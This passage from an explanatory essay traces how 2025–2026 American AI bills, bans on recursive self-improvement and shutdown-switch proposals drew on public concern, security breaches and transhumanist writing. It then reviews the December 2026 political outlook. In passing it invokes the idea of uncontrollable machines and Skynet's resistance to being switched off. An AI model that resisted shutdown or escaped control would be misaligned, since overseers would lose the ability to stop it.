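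Such worries would have produced AI laws even if nobody had written about superintelligence. By 2025, parents were suing chatbot companies over their children's suicides, and in an August 2026 survey cited by The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. The break-ins would also have led to audits and security rules without any theory about machine minds, because companies and governments already had such rules to guard against human hackers.

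The transhumanists' contribution is easier to see in the bans. Hacking alone would justify only penalties for hacking, but to prohibit a kind of machine that does not yet exist, legislators needed the idea that it might be uncontrollable. They got that idea, and the word for it, from a tradition that includes Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Casar said that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", the process that Good described in 1965 and Yudkowsky tried to start in 2000. Good was not part of the transhumanist movement, and Hinton became alarmed mainly by watching real systems improve, so someone would probably have proposed a ban eventually even without the movement, perhaps with a definition more like Sobel's.

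No clause in any of these proposals seems to depend on a film. The shutdown switch comes closest, since Skynet's operators try to turn it off in the Terminator films. But factories had emergency stops long before the first of those films came out in 1984, and Wiener discussed how to stop a learning machine in 1960. Politicians on every side did borrow some phrases from films to promote or mock the proposals.

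### December 2026

By early December Congress had passed none of the bills in the table. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona want the new majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Some people on the left disagree. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger is the "technofascists" who own the software. In London, demonstrators held a March Against AI Extinction.

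The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects some Republicans to help with new rules, but also expects passing them to be difficult because Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both houses. At a December hearing about Nvidia and the danger of powerful chips reaching China, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the company's conduct showed that technology executives could not police themselves.

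For now they largely do. A company that ignores the September accord will have broken a promise to the president, but not a law.
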